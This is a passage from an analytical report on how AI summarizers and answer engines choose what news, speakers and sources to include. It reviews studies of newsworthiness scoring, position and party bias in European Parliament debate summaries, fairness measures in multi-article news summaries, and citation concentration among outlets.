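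The models' stated priorities were closer to the experts' views than their summaries were. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.25 for its summaries. All three physicians gave statistical results the top score of 5, and the models rated them 4.0 on average, but the summaries gave them prominence equivalent to only 2.5. In astrophysics, experts rated a study's broader context 2.4, since they would already know it, and the models rated it 3.4, but its prominence in the summaries was equivalent to 4.6.

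An editor who asks an assistant whether policy matters more than personal insults may get a sensible answer that does little to predict what its summaries will contain. This gap between answers and summaries was smaller for the stronger models in the study and may be smaller still for current ones, but editors can only find out by checking the summaries.

### Asking a model what is newsworthy

Some newsrooms want a model to rate newsworthiness explicitly, because reporters have more press releases, reports and trade articles than they can read. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested this on a narrow beat, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. They prompted models to pick out each example of a newsroom using AI and score its newsworthiness from 1 to 5, considering timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general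 audience.

The prompt matters as much as the model here. This prompt made controversy a reason for a higher score, in addition to any preference for conflict that a model had learned in training.

Three of the researchers read 20 articles, found 75 examples in them and rated each one. OpenAI's o3 model found 72 of the 75 and added seven that the humans hadn't listed. A smaller model, o4-mini, found 65 and added two. The models' ratings seemed close to the humans' average.

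| Model | Exact match | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| o3 | 44.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4% | 71.6% |

Coming within one point on a five-point scale is easy, however, because someone who gives every item a 3 will be within one point of any rating from 2 to 4. The human averages also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 points, calculated from the study's error figures. Giving every item the overall human average would have produced a smaller squared error than any of the models did. The models tended to score an item higher when the humans did, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.52, but their scores were too high overall. The human ratings were also an unreliable standard, because agreement between pairs of raters ranged from almost none (0.03) to weak (0.29) on a scale where 0 is chance.

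Hagar and colleagues then ran o3 on live material for a week. It processed 89 articles, at a cost of about 15 cents per daily run, and extracted 274 examples. One of the researchers, who reports on this beat, reviewed a random sample of 20. The average ratings were close, at 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but ratings of individual items were within one point of each other only 46.7% of the time. With a sample that small, the percentage must mean seven cases out of 15. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the rate is far below the 86% in the first test.

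When o3 rated an item higher than the reporter did, the item was consistently vague. One was just "AI-driven investigative tools", which might make a story after a lot more reporting. When o3 rated an item lower, it seemed to undervalue practical effects and overvalue technical novelty. A summarizer with the same tendencies might rank a council's announcement of an "innovative civic platform" above a change in library hours. However, these comparisons rely on one reporter's view of one beat, and another journalist might have preferred different leads.

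The system was still modestly useful. The reporter agreed with o3 on about half of the items it rated 4 or 5. Three of the items they agreed on were new to the reporter, which is a decent return for a few cents a day. A reporter can throw out the weak half of such a list, but in an automatic feed no one removes it before it reaches readers.

### Learning from front pages

A developer can also skip the written criteria and train a model on editors' decisions. Welsh and colleagues used models of this kind to compare Breitbart with *Mother Jones*. The models were based on NewsHomepages, a collection of 363,340 snapshots from 2019 to 2024. The researchers first had to train an image-recognition model to find the box that each article occupied on the page.

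For the *New York Times*, when the best version predicted that an item would be the larger of the two, it was right about 93% of the time. This may be partly because the model was given each item's text as it appeared on the homepage. Bigger items often have longer headlines and summaries, so a model could do well just by comparing their lengths. When the researchers combined size with position, which is harder to guess from length, precision fell to 82% and the model identified 70% of the favored items.

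Performance varied widely among the other outlets. On a combined measure of precision and coverage that runs from 0 to 100, the model for *The Daily Climate* scored 81 and the model for the technology site Ars Technica scored 17.5. More training data didn't reliably improve the scores. Some outlets may not arrange their homepages by a consistent policy, or their policy may have little to do with the words in the articles.

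The researchers also had each outlet's model rank policies from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, its city council, by newsworthiness. The top ten depended heavily on which outlet's homepage the model was trained on. The Weather Channel model's list included a measure on nutrient pollution from wastewater, while the *Wall Street Journal* model's included contract changes and bond sales. The *Mother Jones* model's list included protections for the city's sanctuary policy, which limits cooperation with federal immigration enforcement.

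The researchers presented the results to a group of journalists, and 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a tool. Their approval doesn't show that the rankings were right. Welsh and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the *Journal*'s editors would have ranked those policies, so there is nothing to check the model against. The exercise does show that "newsworthy" has no single meaning for a model to learn. A model trained on one outlet's front page copies that outlet's priorities. If it is trained on thousands of outlets, it learns a mix of priorities that no editor chose.

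### Yahoo 100

Commercial products usually combine a model's judgment with other signals. For example, Yahoo 100, a list of trending stories on Yahoo's website, runs on Yahoo Scout, an answer engine that Yahoo (2026) released in beta to American users in January. According to PPC Land's *Yahoo unleashes Scout to reclaim its place in AI search wars*, Anthropic's Claude generates Scout's answers, and the system draws on 500 million user profiles and records of 18 trillion consumer events a year. In March, Yahoo (2026) told advertisers that Scout was "the connective tissue across the entire Yahoo product portfolio". Schwartz (2026) reports in *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More* that Scout had left beta and processed more than 3 billion answers by November.

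*Meet Yahoo's Latest AI-Powered Feed Yahoo 100* (Moon, 2026) lists four inputs to the feed: Claude, Microsoft's Bing search engine, Yahoo's own data and Yahoo's editors. Moon quotes a description of the list as using Scout "to identify emerging stories and generate summaries". Moon attributes a second description, "a dynamic, real-time snapshot of trending storylines", to Scout itself and links to a chat. Scout may well have been repeating Yahoo's own wording, but a chatbot's answer is weaker evidence of how a product works than company documentation.

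If the first description is right, Yahoo 100 makes all four of the decisions in the council example, from whether the meeting appears at all to how the summary describes the quarrel. Unlike a front page, a "trending" list is supposed to reflect what people are already paying attention to, so a story that spreads because it makes people angry can make the list without a person or machine judging it important.

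Moon's main complaint is that, over three months, only 3% of the stories at the top of the list each morning were right-leaning. Moon works for the Media Research Center, a conservative American group whose stated mission is to "document and combat the falsehoods and censorship of the news media". The group campaigns against what it sees as left-wing bias, so its count deserves the same scrutiny as a company's figures about its own product.

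A morning count captures only part of a list that changes throughout the day. A more serious problem is deciding whether a story is right-leaning. Such counts often classify stories by publisher. *87% Left-Leaning*, a February 2026 report on Yahoo News by the same group, NewsBusters, identifies its examples by headline and outlet, such as *Salon* and *The New Republic*. Those two are openly left-wing, but an outlet's reputation is a poor guide to a news agency's story about a storm or a football result.

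*Yahoo News Has Long Been Lean Left*, by AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, provides a comparison from before Scout existed. AllSides collected the top ten articles on the Yahoo News homepage at 10 a.m. Eastern time every day for two weeks in June 2025. Of these 140 articles, 53% came from outlets it places on the left, 33% from the center and 2% from the right. The ratings apply to whole outlets rather than individual articles, and the left group includes the Associated Press, one of the world's largest suppliers of routine news.

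Yahoo News and Yahoo 100 are different feeds, and the two groups may classify outlets differently, so the 2% and 3% figures aren't a before-and-after comparison of AI's effect. But the earlier figure shows that Yahoo could have a tiny share of right-leaning sources without Scout. The cause could be Yahoo's licensing deals, its editors, its readers' habits or the mix of outlets that publish the most. To isolate Claude's contribution, an auditor would need to compare the list of candidate stories before and after the model ranked them, or give the model the same stories with the outlets' names removed.

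Even a perfect count of outlets would measure only citation, in the sense used in the council example, and would miss much of what determines who gets attention. A left-wing site may quote a Republican senator at length, and a conservative site may do the same for a Democrat, so the auditor would also have to read the summaries and record which actors they name and whose claims they repeat.

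## Whose voices survive when many speakers are summarized?

Parliamentary debates make it easier to check whose claims a summary repeats, because the transcript records who spoke, in what order and for which party. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used European Parliament transcripts to look for *inclusion bias*, a systematic tendency to leave some groups or speakers out of summaries.

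The researchers took 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They wanted each debate both in English and in the original mixture of languages, so they used debates from before the Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarized both versions of each debate by four methods, producing 2,000 summaries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of Google's Gemma 3. All are now at least a year old.

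### Finding a speaker in a summary

The usual scores for summaries compare the whole summary with the whole source. ROUGE counts the word sequences they share. BERTScore uses a language model to match each word with the most similar word in the other text, so it can recognize some paraphrases. Neither checks who said what. The average debate in this sample had about 25 speeches, so a summary can omit one speaker and still match most of the text. The omission barely affects the score if another speaker made a similar point.

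Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary speakers. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
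| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both ordinary scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below the summary that drops Ringo. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the paraphrase slightly above the two bad summaries.

For the real debates, the researchers scored speakers in two steps:

1. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3, read only the finished summary and extracted whatever it attributed to a given speaker, sorted into issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
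2. BERTScore compared this reconstruction with the original speech. The result is the speaker's *fidelity*. A speaker who doesn't appear in the summary has an empty reconstruction and scores zero.

Recall and precision, the two components of BERTScore, helped to separate problems of inclusion from problems of misrepresentation. Low recall means that little of the speech reached the summary, while low precision means that the speech doesn't support what the summary attributes to the speaker.

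The extraction step seems reliable. Three experts checked 30 reconstructions and judged 96% of them correct, and when the researchers swapped Qwen3 for other models, the scores stayed similar (correlations of 0.74 or more). The fidelity scores are useful mainly for comparing speakers, because a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of a speech survived.

### First, middle and last

*Position bias* is a tendency to use material more or less according to where it stands in the input. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the fidelity scores. Let *x* be a speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 for the last speech, and let μ be the predicted fidelity. The curve is

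ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

The log odds on the left keep the predictions between 0 and 1, and the squared term allows fidelity to fall and then rise. When Claude Sonnet 4 received all the speeches at once, the coefficients were β₀ = −0.174, β₁ = −4.410 and β₂ = 3.311. Halfway through a debate, *x* is 0.5, so the log odds are −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, and the predicted fidelity is 1 / (1 + e^1.551), or about 0.175. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.22 for the last. Predicted fidelity is lowest, at 0.16, about two-thirds of the way through.

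These predictions for all five models come from the published coefficients. "In stages" refers to the more elaborate of two methods in which the model summarizes each speech separately before combining the summaries.

| Model | All at once: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
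| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When given all the speeches at once, GPT-5 represented everyone fairly well, and its coverage dropped only slightly after the opening. The Claude models strongly favored early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented the final speakers best and omitted many in the middle.

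However, the people who open a parliamentary debate often have a formal role in it, such as presenting the report under discussion, so a good summary might reasonably give them more space. Shuffling the speeches would separate the effect of order from that of role, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report trying this. Still, role can't explain the whole pattern, because the Claude models and the two small models summarized the same debates and favored opposite ends of them.

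### Asking for equal attention, or working in stages

The simplest remedy, tested in one of the four methods, is to instruct the model to give equal attention to all speakers. The instruction had no significant effect on the bias towards early or late speakers in any model. With GPT-5, it seems to have lowered fidelity for speakers in every position. The coefficients imply that fidelity fell from 0.50 to 0.32 for the first speaker, from 0.42 to 0.28 in the middle and from 0.40 to 0.24 at the end. This is a guess, but GPT-5 may have responded to the instruction by describing what "members" or "several speakers" thought, which would leave less for Qwen3 to attribute to anyone by name.

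Changing the procedure worked better. In the simpler staged method, the model fills in a short form for each speech, listing its issues, positions, arguments, proposals and a few quotations, and then writes the final summary from the forms. In the more elaborate method, the model first combines the forms into four summaries, one each for issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then writes the final summary from those. For a debate of 25 speeches, this second method takes about 30 requests to the model instead of one.

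Adding the thematic step roughly halved the gap between Claude Sonnet 4's best-represented and worst-represented positions, and nearly removed it for Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The simpler method did not significantly change the order effect in the Claude models and made it worse in the small ones. With Phi-4, it raised the last speaker's predicted fidelity from 0.19 to 0.55 but left fidelity for the middle at 0.08. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that working in stages consistently reduces the bias, but their coefficients support this only for the version with the thematic step.

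Staging can even out how speakers are treated without improving the summary. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker lost much more than the middle speaker gained. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ravaut and colleagues, who found that staging helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other field they tried. Their explanation is that stages work when they follow a real structure in the material, such as the parts of a political argument.

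*MODS* (2025) applies a similar idea to questions on which documents disagree, treating each document as a member of a panel. For each topic in an outline, the system queries each relevant document separately with a tailored question and collects the answers before writing. This stops one long or forceful document from dominating, and it improved coverage of the different perspectives. But separate questioning can also introduce errors. The system misjudged whether a document answered yes or no 20% of the time.

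### Language and party

The summaries represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, particularly if their language has little text online, which the researchers estimated from its number of Wikipedia articles. Language had a smaller effect than speaking order. In Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the effect of language was undetectable for speakers in the middle of a debate, because those models represented them so badly in any language.

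The researchers expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it didn't. They suggest that the translations may have lost information, since the Parliament often translates smaller languages through a third language. The measurement may also be at fault. In both versions, the score was based on comparing an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using software that handles some languages better than others. If the software were weak in Estonian or Maltese, those speakers would score lower even if the summary were perfect. This result is much less certain than the one about order.

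Cunningham and colleagues also found differences by party. After adjusting for speaking order, the Claude models represented left-of-center groups more fully than other groups. Phi-4 did the same, but only when it worked in stages, because otherwise it left out too many speakers for a party difference to show. The difference was in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what left-of-center speakers said.

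The adjustment accounted for speaking order but not for the speaker's role, the length of the speech or the subject. The same gap could arise if left-of-center members gave speeches that were easier to condense, or more often presented the report under debate. The study is also weaker evidence about misrepresentation than it seems, because the researchers gave speakers who were missing from a summary a perfect precision score, on the grounds that nothing false had been attributed to them. A group whose members are often left out will therefore look accurately represented.

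### Several articles about one event

News summarizers usually work with a few articles that overlap heavily. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, built the FairNews dataset for this case. It groups 742 American news articles into 181 events. Each event has about four articles, totaling no more than 5,000 words, with at least one each from a left, center and right outlet as rated by AllSides. The researchers had 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarize each event, and scored the summaries on five measures of fairness.

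| Measure | What it compares | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralization | Share of sentences with a neutral tone | 36% to 53% |
| Equal fairness | Gap between the most and least represented leanings | 48 to 61 points |
| Ratio fairness | Distance between the mix of leanings in the input and in the summary | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Entity coverage | Share of the named people, organizations and places that the summary keeps | 6.7% to 10.3% |
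| Entity sentiment | Difference in tone towards the two most frequent names | 0.28 to 0.34 |

Ratio fairness measures how much of the input's mix would have to move, and how far, to match the summary's mix. In one of the study's examples, the input is a third each left, center and right, and the summary is 15% left, 20% center and 65% right. Matching the summary takes moving 18 percentage points from left to center and then 32 from center to right, so the distance is 0.50.

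Entity coverage bears most directly on who gets attention. The summaries dropped more than nine in ten of the names in the articles. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the summaries ran to only a few hundred words, but the choice of names still matters. A sample summary of articles about possible pardons in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election kept 13 of 74 names. The people among them were Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump, Robert Mueller, Paul Manafort and Adam Schiff. The summary left out FBI agents, foreign politicians and other secondary figures. This is only one example, but it fits Galtung and Ruge's prediction that each link in the chain would favor elite people again.

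Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias: an instruction to balance perspectives, the role of an unbiased assistant, step-by-step guidelines, and a list of each publisher's leaning. The prompts improved or worsened tone and the balance of leanings, depending on the model. But in all three model families, the summaries covered fewer names than with the plain prompt. Huang and colleagues describe these effects as small in an appendix. Even so, an editor who asks for balance may get a summary that names fewer people, and wouldn't notice by checking only its tone.

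Medium-sized models tended to do best in the paper's overall ranking, which combines all five measures. Two of those measures depend on software that classifies text as left, center or right.

### Can software tell which side a sentence is on?

In one test, Huang and colleagues gave 13 models equal numbers of left, center and right articles about each event. If the summaries had reflected this balance, about a third of each would have matched each leaning. The center's share was only 4% to 22%, depending on the model. The right's share was above a third for every model, reaching 66% for the largest Gemma, and the left's was above a third for eight models. Huang and colleagues conclude that models underrepresent centrist perspectives and overrepresent partisan ones. If so, summarizers might also favor provocative voices, although partisan views aren't necessarily provocative.

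There are good reasons to doubt the measurement. The labels come from bucketresearch's *politicalBiasBERT*, a small language model whose documentation lists a paper only as "coming soon". Its developers trained it on whole articles collected for *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020), but Huang and colleagues used it on single sentences for one of their measures. Volf and Simko (2025) tested the model independently in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57 out of 100 on its own training dataset and between 22 and 50 on eleven other datasets. The 22 was for AI-written statements of about 11 words, which are probably the closest match to a sentence from a summary. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33.

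Work by Baly and colleagues suggests why it does so badly. Their own model of this kind labeled 80% of articles correctly when it had seen other articles from the same outlets in training. For unfamiliar outlets, its accuracy was 37%, below the 42% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. It had mostly learned to recognize outlets by their style. They later raised the figure to 51% by training it to ignore style, and to 72% by adding information about each outlet's Twitter followers. Neither outlet style nor follower information would help such a model label an AI summary, which isn't written in any of these outlets' styles and has no followers.

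The category "center" is also a problem because, in Baly and colleagues' data, it covers articles with a centrist ideology but excludes those without any political slant. A sentence such as "The Senate debated the bill on Tuesday" therefore has no correct label, but the software must assign one. If it tends to label such sentences left or right, summaries full of plain facts will look partisan.

Finally, the comparison uses different measures for the input and the summary. The input is a third centrist according to the publishers' ratings, while the summary is 4% to 22% centrist according to the software. Running the software on the original articles from centrist outlets could show whether the models caused the drop. If it labeled only 15% of that text as centrist, most of the supposed bias would disappear. Without such a check, the loss of centrist content is only an interesting possibility,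 and the figures for each model family's lean to the left or right are just as uncertain.

### Why the two studies disagree about order

Huang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which article comes first. They summarized each event with the articles in random order, then with a left, center or right article first. They ran 195 tests across five measures and 13 models, and none showed a statistically significant difference. They concluded that position bias is no longer a serious problem, but it was the strongest effect found in the European Parliament summaries.

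One possible explanation is the amount of material. A summary of four articles can give each several sentences, but a summary of 25 speeches has to leave out some speakers or combine several in one clause. The articles also report the same event, so a model that neglects one can get most of its facts from the others, while a neglected speech may contain a position that nobody else took.

But the number of texts can't be the whole explanation, because Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, found an order effect with only three. Ma assembled 40 sets of news articles about abortion, each with one in favor of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Ma had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize each set in all six possible orders and instructed it to represent all sides fairly. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, the summary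 was closer to whichever article came first, and the second and third scored equally well. The effect was modest, with position explaining 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support, showed no reliable effect.

Ma compared each summary with each article separately, as Cunningham and colleagues did with speeches. Huang and colleagues' measures can't show which article gained a larger share of the summary. Suppose a summary was 20% left, 30% center and 50% right, and moving a left-wing article to the front made it 50% left, 30% center and 20% right. The left and right shares would have switched, but the gap between the largest and smallest shares would still be 30 points.

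Their tests may also have been too weak. If order had no effect, about ten of the 195 tests should still have come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Getting none is possible because the tests overlap, but it could also mean that differences between events masked the differences between orders. Comparing the orders within each event would have avoided this.

Models also differ, and newer ones generally do better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and a question that only one of them could answer, then varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by no more than 2.7 percentage points in any of the four languages tested, whereas a very small Qwen model's varied by up to 9.8. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. These results are encouraging for answer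 engines, but the models in this test had a question to guide their search. A request to summarize a debate provides no such guide, so the model also has to work out which speakers matter.

Length may affect the direction of the bias too. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), models neglect the middle of inputs that fill up to about half of their context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of coming first fades and material near the end does best. This could explain why Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers, if the debates filled most of their context windows. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews other work in which the bias also varied with the model, the length of the input and the task. A result for four articles may therefore not hold for 25 speakers. Summarizing the same speeches in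 shuffled order, 4, 10 and 25 at a time, would show how much the bias depends on the number of speeches.

### Three meanings of fair

The two studies also define a fair summary differently. Cunningham and colleagues want speakers represented equally well whatever their party, language or place in the debate. Huang and colleagues measure both whether each leaning gets equal space and whether it gets space in proportion to its share of the input. A third view is that space should depend on importance, which is closer to the BBC's "due weight" and to what most editors do.

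Suppose all eleven members of the council from the earlier example speak about the budget. Seven support it and four oppose it, but the opponents talk longer and use 60% of the words. In a 200-word summary, the supporters would get 100 words if each side got equal space, about 127 if each speaker got equal space, and 80 if space were proportional to the words spoken. An editor who cared about importance might spend 150 words on the deficit and the library hours and name only two or three speakers.

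Equal space keeps people in the summary who would otherwise be left out, and it's easy to check. But somebody has to decide what to equalize, and a party can gain space by putting up more speakers or splitting in two. Equal space for each side can also make a fringe view look as well supported as a consensus.

Allocating space proportionally requires fewer decisions from the summarizer and stays close to the source. However, it favors whoever talks or publishes the most and, as in the council example, passes on any imbalance in the coverage.

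Judging by importance can correct such imbalances, and it's what readers usually want from a news report. But it's the hardest approach to audit, because people disagree about what is important, as experts did in the study of content salience maps. Judging importance can also easily turn into judging rank, which would leave backbenchers and ordinary citizens with very little coverage.

Huang and colleagues report a trade-off between equal and proportional fairness. The two models with the smallest gap between leanings, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were also the furthest from matching the proportions of the input. This trade-off probably comes more from the measures than from the principles. In 75 of the 181 events, the input was exactly three articles, one from each leaning, so for those events equal and proportional space were the same. The measures may diverge because one applies the labeling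 software to each sentence and the other applies it to the whole summary. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked a large model to pick the fairest summary, judging by both equal representation and emphasis that matched the source. For an event with five left-wing articles and one right-wing article, no summary could satisfy both.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) distinguishes fairness within each summary from fairness across a whole collection. A one-line phone alert has room for only one of eleven councillors, so it can't be fair to them all, but a year of alerts can be if the same people aren't always chosen. An audit of single alerts would find every one unbalanced, and could miss the more serious problem of a councillor who never appears.

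The choice of definition matters more for some findings than for others. If Claude's summaries contain more from left-of-center parties, someone who judges by importance could argue that those parties made more substantial proposals, and only a close reading of the debates could settle whether they did. Dropping a speaker for coming fourteenth out of 25 is much harder to defend, because moving a speech down the list doesn't make it less important, and none of the three definitions justifies treating it as if it did.

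## How do answer engines choose their sources?

In the parliamentary and FairNews experiments, researchers gave the models a fixed set of texts. An answer engine searches for its own texts, so it can leave out a speaker before the model writes anything.

### From question to citation

When a resident asks an answer engine what happened at Tuesday's council meeting, the engine works through four steps and can leave someone out at each one.

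1. *Writing queries.* The model turns the question into one or more web searches. "Council Hale Ortiz insult" and "council budget library hours" bring up different articles, and only the budget articles quote Moss and Lind.
2. *Receiving a ranking.* A search index returns a list of pages in order. Publishers that block AI crawlers may be missing from it, and a small local site with the only interview with Moss may be too far down to matter.
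3. *Reading.* The system opens some pages and ignores others. At this point it may have little more to go on than a title, a short extract and the outlet's name.
4. *Citing.* The model writes its answer and links to a few of the pages it read. It may have read what Moss said and still leave it out.

These losses compound. If a speaker had an 80% chance of getting through each of the four steps, regardless of what happened at the others, the chance of reaching the reader would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

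Most mistakes seem to arise when chatbots look for sources, before they write an answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026, each about a detail in a BBC News story from the same day. The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the system had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a different source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Three language models sorted the errors into categories and all agreed on just over half of them, so the percentages are approximate, but retrieval errors far outnumber the rest.

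The people left out were often local. Failures on Hindi questions frequently involved village incidents, or statements by people English-language media had barely covered. When a system couldn't find the article that quoted someone, it sometimes made up a plausible answer from general knowledge instead of reporting what the person had said.

An outlet's name can influence what a model chooses to read. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and asked which story showed higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favored particular outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly. Because the stories in each pair differed only in their outlet, the test doesn't measure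 how much these preferences matter when one article is better than another.

An experiment with products, hotels and research papers gives a better idea of how much the source matters. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that an item meeting one requirement fewer than its rival still won about two-thirds of the time if it came from a preferred source and the rival came from a disfavored one. When the sources were swapped, it almost never won. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and so did a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions about the source. Khan and colleagues had much less success when they told models to disregard sources. If the same preference applies to news, an engine could choose a famous paper's budget report over a more complete one from a local paper.

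Outsiders can see only part of what happens between an answer engine reading pages and citing them. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measures the gap between the relevant pages in a model's search log and the pages it cites. But some companies, OpenAI in particular, seem to trim these logs before anyone else sees them, and 7% of the citations by GPT-4o models pointed to pages that weren't in the logs. Most audits therefore start from the citations and work backwards.

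### What five models read about the Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) followed the process from query to citation during the 2026 US midterm elections. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, they asked five AI models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They repeated the question every day for 18 days up to Election Day, from 17 October to 3 November, and recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five for each combination of model, race and day. Because the question was open-ended, each model had to select which information to give voters.

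The models differed even in what they searched for. Grok searched widely, covering the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. Claude looked for polls when preparing 30% of its answers, but looked up the candidates' positions for only 6%. GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions and rarely searched for polls. Searching for polls brings up pages about who is ahead, so Claude's queries tend to lead to the kind of horse-race reporting that Patterson found so common in 2016.

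Their citations also differed. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as elections, more often than any site that averages polls.

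These habits could affect which candidates a voter hears about and who describes them. An election office lists everyone on the ballot, so an engine that reads its site can at least find a minor-party candidate whom pollsters ignored. A campaign site presents the candidate's positions as the candidate wants, without a reporter to challenge them. News reports can challenge those positions, but they also reflect newsrooms' preference for conflict and famous names.

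Each model also relied most on a different news outlet: GPT on the Associated Press (AP), Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on the American public broadcaster PBS, and Grok on the *New York Times*. When Miyazaki and Thompson asked two models the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than a tenth of their sources.

Different sources can still give voters the same information. Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, and a dozen pages may report the same poll. The overlap also depends on whether sources are counted by outlet or by page, since two models that cite different AP articles share an outlet but not a page. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two answers from the *same* model. If that were also low, changing search results might explain much of the difference between models.

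### A few outlets get most of the links

The models favor different outlets, but each tends to rely heavily on a few. The most often quoted figure comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. According to IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026), by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung, the most-cited news source accounts for 34% of all journalistic sources in AI answers.

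*AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the *Guardian* received 27% of ChatGPT's news citations and 37% of Gemini's, while the BBC received 41% on Google's AI Overviews and 31% on Perplexity. These four shares average 34%, but that average combines two outlets, and no single outlet supplied a third of the journalism in AI answers.

Powell and Jung tested the four tools in October and November 2025 with 100 news queries and analyzed more than 2,500 links. Claude generated the queries, which may not resemble what people really ask, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them. IPPR's press statement, *Revealed* (2026), reports that ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers. This is compatible with the *Guardian*'s 27% share of links, because one answer can contain several links, but it makes the newspaper look twice as dominant.

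Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used questions that real people asked on the AI Search Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI search systems and choose the better one. Over seven weeks from March to May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations containing 366,087 citations, of which 9% were to news outlets. The results below cover only those news citations.

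| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of different outlets | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. With *U* outlets, where outlet *i* receives *xᵢ* citations and the average is *x̄*, it is

G = (1 / (2U²x̄)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one outlet gets nearly all of them. It can rise even when the reader gets a wider choice of outlets. Suppose an engine cites four outlets five times each, which gives a coefficient of 0. If it then adds four more outlets and cites each of them once, the coefficient rises to 0.33, even though the reader now has twice as many outlets and the largest one's share has fallen from 25% to 21%. This helps explain why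 Perplexity, whose models cited far more outlets than Google's, many of them only once or twice, scores higher in the table.

Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations, and the AP another 12.2%. Both are news agencies whose reports other outlets reprint. The four Norwegian newspapers that Galtung and Ruge studied depended on agencies even more, and the two researchers worried that the world's news passed through so few organizations.

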